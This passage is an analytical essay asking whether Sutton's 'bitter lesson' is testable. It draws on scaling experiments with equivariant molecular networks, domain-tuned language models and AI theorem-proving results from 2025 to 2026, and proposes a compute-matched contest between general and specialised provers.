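| Brehmer and colleagues | Yes, at many budgets | Equivariant network ahead by a similar factor throughout |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | Yes, at many budgets | Equivariant networks ahead by a growing factor |
| Kreiman and colleagues | Yes, at one budget | Near tie |
| Elhag and colleagues | No match reported | Transformer close to small equivariant networks |

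The two studies that measured how fast models improve with compute both favour built-in structure. However, neither measured this for a plain transformer on molecules, which is the comparison a defender of the bitter lesson would most want to see.

### Language models tuned to a domain

Language has no exact symmetry like rotation, so language researchers must ask the looser question of whether a network suited to one kind of text learns that text better than a general-purpose one. Damien Teney's group studied this through activation functions, the simple curves a network applies to individual numbers between its larger calculations. One common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Stacking more layers would add little without these curves, so their shape strongly affects what a network learns easily.

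Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, let training choose the curve's shape for a given task, then trained new models from scratch with that shape fixed. The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. For example, models learned four-digit addition two to three times faster. But a curve tuned to one task often made a model worse than a standard transformer at another. On ordinary language and code, the gains were small but carried over well between datasets.

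The group followed this in November 2026 with *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, for which it trained over 6,000 language models with 40 to 120 million weights on seven datasets, including web text, Wikipedia, children's stories, program code and school mathematics. The tuned models beat standard transformers on all seven, although all they kept from the tuning stage was 128 numbers describing two curves. Curves tuned to web text also worked well for children's stories. Curves tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code, and most did not transfer even between types of mathematics question.

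The group also ruled out the possibility that the curves only reflected surface statistics, such as how often each token occurs. When they tuned the curves on text with the tokens scrambled, which preserves those statistics, the resulting curves worked very poorly.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether tuning changes how fast models improve with compute. On a set of mathematics questions, tuning raised accuracy from 86.2 to 87.0 percent in a 4-layer model and from 88.4 to 89.7 percent in a 12-layer one, so the benefit did not shrink as the model grew. In the earlier work on children's stories, the benefit was largest in the widest models, but it was also larger early in training. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may vanish with more data, and the November paper calls the effect of scale an open question.

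Sutton could accept even a lasting benefit, because training produced the curves, not a linguist or mathematician. It would be a bigger problem for someone who reads the bitter lesson as a reason to use one standard architecture for everything.

### What the results refute, and how a defender can reply

If Sutton's causal claim held for every kind of knowledge, built-in geometry would have helped less as compute grew. In the molecule experiment it helped more as compute grew, at least at the scales tested. The result contradicts both that broad version of the claim and the common view that a network's design shifts its error by a constant factor without changing the slope of the scaling curve. It does not refute the forecast, which has no date.

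A defender of the Bitter Lesson can reasonably say that the experiments were too small, since the largest unconstrained run on molecules used about a billionth of the compute of the largest known training run. But on the current curves, the general method does worse relative to methods with built-in structure as compute increases. The defender therefore has to predict that the curves will bend, and should say at roughly what amount of compute.

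eSEN's limit on neighbours is a plausible reason for a bend. Each atom collects information directly from at most 30 others within 6 ångströms. Electrical forces reach further, so this approximation could stop the network's error from falling below a certain level, which an exact symmetry would not do. The unconstrained network had the same limit, so the experiment did not test whether the limit makes improvement level off. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer had no such limit, and its later layers attended over longer distances for atoms with few others around them.

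Another defence is that exact symmetries are a special case. Most of what experts know about chess or grammar is incomplete and has exceptions, whereas the laws of physics are the same in every direction. On this view, which is close to Rezende's, the bitter lesson applies to rules of thumb but not to exact laws. This version is easier to defend and still makes predictions, such as that limits on neighbours will disappear from the best molecular networks while equivariance stays. But Sutton's version is broader, and under it designers should leave out even symmetries and the laws of physics.

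eSEN outperformed the unconstrained network, which also learns from data and has less built-in structure. Counting eSEN's success as a victory for general methods, because it learns from data and improves with compute, would therefore be a weaker answer.

A larger experiment could decide between these positions. Kreiman and colleagues trained their billion-weight transformer in about 750 GPU-hours on A100 chips. At that rate, a run of 10^21 FLOPs would take about four days on 100 chips. Data would be a tighter constraint than compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that data and model size should grow together, which implies about 1.6 billion molecules at this budget, while the full public collection has about 100 million. But the slopes held when they reused a small sample many times, so 16 passes through the full collection might be enough. If their curves continue, the unconstrained network's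 error at 10^21 FLOPs will be about 50 times eSEN's. A defender who thinks the gap will close could predict a ratio below 6.5, the value at the largest unconstrained run so far. The defender could also add a plain transformer to the comparison, as the general method's best chance.

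## What the thesis predicts beyond "scaling works until it stops"

A defender of the bitter lesson who names a ratio in advance can be proved wrong. More often, supporters count every larger model that does better as confirmation. When larger models stop doing better, they say that one general method has reached its limit and researchers need another. Critics reply that a thesis compatible with both outcomes amounts to "scaling works until it stops".

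Metavert's *Scaling Hypothesis vs The Bitter Lesson*, a commentary page, treats this flexibility as a strength of the thesis. It reports that by early 2026 AI companies were getting diminishing returns from more training and turning to models that compute for longer on each question. It argues that the bitter lesson needs no revision because it doesn't specify which general method will scale. But if no result from the largest models could require a revision, the thesis made no prediction about those results.

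### The scaling hypothesis

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) examine the closely related claim that the cognitive ability of AI grows with compute. They trace this claim partly to Sutton's essay and split it into weak and strong versions.

The weak version is that a model's loss on data it has not trained on falls as a power law of compute. Early studies of vision, language and audio found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35, so ten times as much compute removed between 15 and 55 percent of the error. The loss could stop falling, as sceptics of language models expect, which would refute the claim. Engineers rely on these laws when they test designs on small models before paying for a large one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the weak version uninteresting, because few people would care about the loss if it were unrelated to what models can do.

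Taken literally, the weak version is bound to fail, because a pure power law falls toward zero while the loss on text has a floor above zero. Adding a floor to the formula fixes this but makes the claim harder to refute, because a curve that flattens then counts against it only if someone estimated the floor beforehand.

Researchers connect loss to ability by arguing that a model can't predict new text well by memorizing old text. It has to find regularities, and it may end up modelling the processes that produced the text. There is some evidence for this. A language model trained on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board, which affected the moves it predicted.

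The strong version is that new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as the loss falls. This is the version people care about, but it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or how much compute they will take. If a larger model gains no new ability, a believer can wait for an even larger one. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". Some cognitive scientists also describe human abilities as emergent, but they start with abilities that people have and try to show how simpler parts produce them, and those explanations can fail.

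Researchers dispute whether abilities appear suddenly. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right, and a model gets each token right with probability p. The chance of a perfect answer is p^10, which goes from 0.1 percent to 3, 35 and 90 percent as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. A graph of perfect answers would therefore show a leap even though the model's accuracy on each token improved steadily.

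This explanation makes emergence less mysterious, but it doesn't predict which ability will emerge next. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that people often don't know how a complex task divides into simpler steps until they have solved it. So even an exact forecast of a model's loss may not show which new tasks it will solve.

A later definition is easier to test. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if models above a certain loss lack it and models below that loss have it. Once researchers have found this threshold in one family of models, they can predict that any other model with a lower loss will have the ability. But they can't find the threshold until they have seen the ability in at least one model.

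Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests made for people measure the same thing in machines. People who score well on one reasoning test tend to score well on others, which suggests that the tests measure a common ability. There is no such evidence for a language model's IQ score. This objection matters less in mathematics, where a computer-checked proof of an open problem is an achievement whatever ability produced it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend using several measures and registering predictions before an experiment. In October 2025, PhilSci Archive, a repository for the philosophy of science, still listed their paper only as a conference item.

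### A claim about the gap

A scaling law describes one method, whereas the bitter lesson ranks two. If language models stop improving, the bitter lesson can still hold, as long as every knowledge-based rival has stopped at a worse level. If they keep improving on schedule, that doesn't support the thesis if a rival with more built-in structure improves just as fast. The critics are therefore right about the evidence people usually cite, the rise or stall of a single method, but the thesis does make a prediction about the gap between methods.

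The ratio of two errors can be a misleading measure of that gap. Suppose the general method's error is 2·C^(−0.1) + 0.5 and the structured method's is C^(−0.1) + 0.5, where C is compute. At every budget, the general method needs 1,024 times as much compute to match the structured one. But as C grows from 1 to 10 billion, the errors fall from 2.5 and 1.5 to 0.7 and 0.6, because both approach the same floor of 0.5. Their ratio drops from about 1.67 to 1.17, which makes built-in structure seem to have lost most of its value.

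A better measure is the compute multiplier, M, which is how many times as much compute the general method needs to match its rival. At M = 1 they are level, and below 1 the general method is ahead. If the errors are A·C^(−α) for the general method and B·C^(−β) for the structured one, with no floors, M is the solution of

A·(M·C)^(−α) = B·C^(−β),

which gives

M = (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1).

With A/B = 2 and α = 0.1, the multiplier starts at 1,024. After a millionfold increase in compute, it is about 1 if β is 0.05, still 1,024 if β is 0.1, and about a million if β is 0.15.

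People who argue about the bitter lesson often have one of four hypotheses in mind, and each allows different curves:

| Hypothesis | Multiplier as compute grows | What the hypothesis forbids |
|---|---|---|
| All methods improve with compute | Any shape | A method whose error stops falling |
| Hybrids are best at every budget | Any shape that stays above 1 | A budget at which the method without the structure draws level |
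| The advantage of built-in structure shrinks to nothing | Falls to 1 | A multiplier that levels off above 1 or keeps rising |
| The advantage of built-in structure grows | Rises | A multiplier that stays flat or falls |

Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge does harm is true only if the multiplier falls below 1. A graph of one method's falling error is consistent with every row of the table, so only a comparison of two methods over a range of budgets can distinguish the hypotheses.

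The claim about hybrids can also become trivial. If designers give a network hand-made features as an extra input, the network can learn to ignore them. With enough data, the hybrid will then do about as well as a network without those features, but only because it has become the general method. A fair test needs structure that the network can't ignore, such as convolution's shared weights.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) cites Stockfish as a hybrid that won. Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero with the help of a neural network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's largest. That supports the hybrid hypothesis at the compute budgets used in chess tournaments. Testing whether the advantage shrinks or grows as compute increases would require playing the same match with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much compute on each side.

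The experiments on images and physics don't all fall in the same row. Convolution's advantage disappeared in the Vision Transformer comparison, equivariance kept a roughly constant advantage in the experiments on colliding objects, and the advantage of detailed geometry grew in those on molecules. Every method that stayed in those comparisons improved with compute, which fits the hypothesis that all methods improve, but that hypothesis doesn't explain any of the differences.

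### What the mathematics of 2026 can show

Mathematics seems a promising place to compare general and specialised systems, because both now prove difficult theorems. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with a general-purpose model. Scientific American reported that the model worked without the internet or mathematical software, and The Decoder quotes OpenAI's researchers as crediting general reinforcement learning and more computation per question. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system with components made for theorem proving, reached the same medal standard that year. The two systems' compute was not matched.

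Specialised systems remained strong after that. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system with a prover trained in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a separate model that breaks each theorem into smaller lemmas. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates within nine hours.

General models then began to settle open research problems. One disproved a longstanding conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said it had not trained this model specifically for mathematics or equipped it to search through proof strategies.

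The Navier–Stokes proof took far more organization. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that worked for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Staff told some groups to look for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others to look for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved the related Euler problem, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used software to collect each group's most useful ideas and guide the other groups with them. These were mostly decisions about how to allocate compute, but they depended on people recognizing that the Euler result mattered.

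A mathematician played a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The proof combined human and AI work, but Alpöge contributed his knowledge by guiding the search as it went on, whereas Sutton's essay is about knowledge that designers put into a system beforehand.

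These results refute the view that research mathematics requires a system built for mathematics. They also fit the hypothesis that all methods improve with compute. They don't show whether a specialised prover with the same 130 billion tokens would have done better or worse, because OpenAI reports no such run. According to Forkast, a Caltech team led by Anima Anandkumar released a solution that week to a nearby problem, the version without viscosity. The team used a structured method, a physics-informed network, which is trained to satisfy known physical equations. But the two systems were not tested on the same problem with the same budget.

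OpenAI's October release is more useful because it includes failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, of which 63 percent are full solutions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result used, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. Together, these figures give roughly one point on a curve of results against compute. Repeating the attempts with a tenth of the compute and with ten times as much would give the curve, and running a specialised prover on the same 4,000 problems would give a second curve to compare it with. OpenAI would also have to stop selecting which attempts to present. For an earlier set of proofs, it said that it sometimes presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people, and that the process fell short of a properly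 controlled evaluation.

### A rule of thumb

Nielsen treats the lesson as a heuristic and would decide each case by experiment. He expects the lesson to weaken gradually as the price of computing power falls more slowly. A heuristic can have exceptions, so no single project refutes it, but people can still judge whether it is a good rule by its record and its drawbacks.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 30 would succeed. The rule "fund only what benefits from more compute" selects 40, and 20 of those succeed. That is a success rate of 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for all proposals, but the rule also excludes 10 projects that would have succeeded. If each project costs 1 unit and each success is worth 5, following the rule yields 20 × 5 − 40 = 60, while funding everything yields 30 × 5 − 100 = 50. If each success is worth 10, following the rule yields 160 and funding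 everything yields 200. Whether the rule is worth following therefore depends on the value of a success as well as on the rule's record.

What a person stands to lose also depends on what else they could do. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on OpenAI's early bet on scale. OpenAI had neither DeepMind's long-term funding nor its enormous staff, so it could not have competed by DeepMind's methods and would lose little if the bet failed. By contrast, a university group with excellent chemists but only eight graphics chips could agree with OpenAI about every scaling curve and still be right to build knowledge of chemistry into its models.

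### A research programme

Others might defend the lesson as a research programme in Lakatos's sense. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) treats the use of neural networks as brain models this way, judging it by its progress over time rather than as a single falsifiable hypothesis. For the bitter lesson, the protected core would be that general methods overtake structured ones as compute grows. The adjustable assumptions would concern which network to use, what data it needs and where to use the compute.

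*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) observes that researchers committed to a type of model try to solve problems without abandoning it, and that when deep learning fails they may blame a lack of compute or data. Lakatos would allow this up to a point, but he did not give up on testing, as *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) notes. He required each new version of a theory to predict more than the last, and evidence to confirm at least some of the new predictions (*Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, 2023).

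By that standard, the bitter lesson has a thin record. The Vision Transformer is the best candidate for a successful novel prediction, although Sutton's praise of convolution weakens the case. The growing advantage of building geometry into molecular networks is, so far, a failure for the programme.

The same standard applies when developers start scaling something new, for instance computation per question instead of training. In 2019 Sutton recommended both search and learning, and search uses compute while a system works on a problem, so the move is more than an excuse invented after training gains slowed. However, he did not predict when it would happen or how much it would help. A supporter could make it count as progress by forecasting, for example, that ten times more computation per question will raise a model's score from 40 to 50 percent.

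Even a correct forecast of this kind would only support a scaling law for thinking time. The bitter lesson also requires that the extra time help a general model more than a specialised one, and specialised provers can use the time too. If supporters wait for each axis of scaling to stall before naming the next, they are protecting the thesis from refutation.

One way to prevent such rescues is to count all compute together. Suppose the Navier–Stokes model used a trillion weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. Writing 130 billion tokens would then have taken about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, not counting the compute for the text the agents read. That is about 1/2,000 of the compute used in the largest known training run. If a comparison limited only total compute, each side could divide it freely between training and thinking, and no one would need to defend a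 switch from scaling one to scaling the other.

### A test

The test could use theorem proving, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct. After both sides have finished their systems, independent mathematicians would translate 1,000 theorems from new papers into Lean, and the systems would try to prove them without internet access. Half the theorems should come from fields that the specialised provers' training did not cover, since *LAMP* (2026) reports that such provers are less effective on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

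Success here would not show that the thesis holds in every domain. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) objects that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed-ended, whereas common sense is open-ended. A similar objection applies to theorem proving, so a second test should use an open-ended task, such as unfamiliar household chores.

Both sides would start from the same language model and could practise with Lean. The structured side could add anything designed for mathematics, such as a model that sketches lemmas or a procedure for searching proof steps. The general side could use only methods that its builders also apply, unchanged, to other checkable tasks such as programming. Each side would publish a list of its parts beforehand, and a neutral panel would rule on disputed items before anyone saw a score, so that nobody could reclassify a part afterwards.

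Suitable rival systems exist. *LEAP* compared several on the same problems, including a general model working alone, a specialised prover, a combination of the two and a general coding agent. Supporters of each approach should build their own entry, so that nobody can blame a loss on the other side's poor implementation.

The systems would run at five budgets from 10^19 to 10^23 FLOPs, counting all compute used after the shared starting model. At the speed Kreiman and colleagues reached with their molecular transformer, the largest run would take 1,000 A100 chips about a month, though generating text is usually less efficient. The deadline could be the end of 2028.

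The measure would be the compute multiplier at scores that both systems reach. With 1,000 theorems, chance can shift a score near 50 percent by about 3 points either way. If tenfold more compute raises scores by 10 points, the change in the multiplier between two budgets is uncertain by a factor of about four. The two sides should therefore agree to treat any change smaller than that as no change.

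| Reading | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| In the past, methods that exploited computation won | None, since only a fair count of past contests could do so |
| General methods will eventually win in every domain | The general system is still behind at 10^23 FLOPs, provided that supporters accepted this limit and the deadline |
| Built-in knowledge levels off and then does harm | The multiplier stays flat or rises; against harm alone, it falls to 1 and stays there |
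| Researchers should stop building in what they know | The structured parts save more in compute than they cost to design |
| Scale is all you need | The two systems score differently on the same budget |
| Hybrids are best at every budget | The general system draws level at any budget |
| The advantage of built-in structure grows | The multiplier stays flat or falls |

The general system might lose at every budget tested while the multiplier falls. Suppose the multiplier is 50 when the structured system has 10^19 FLOPs and 5 when it has 10^22. If the trend continues, the two systems will perform equally well at just over 10^24. Supporters of the general system could fairly ask for one more run at that budget, about ten times the largest in the test, if they agreed beforehand to accept the result.
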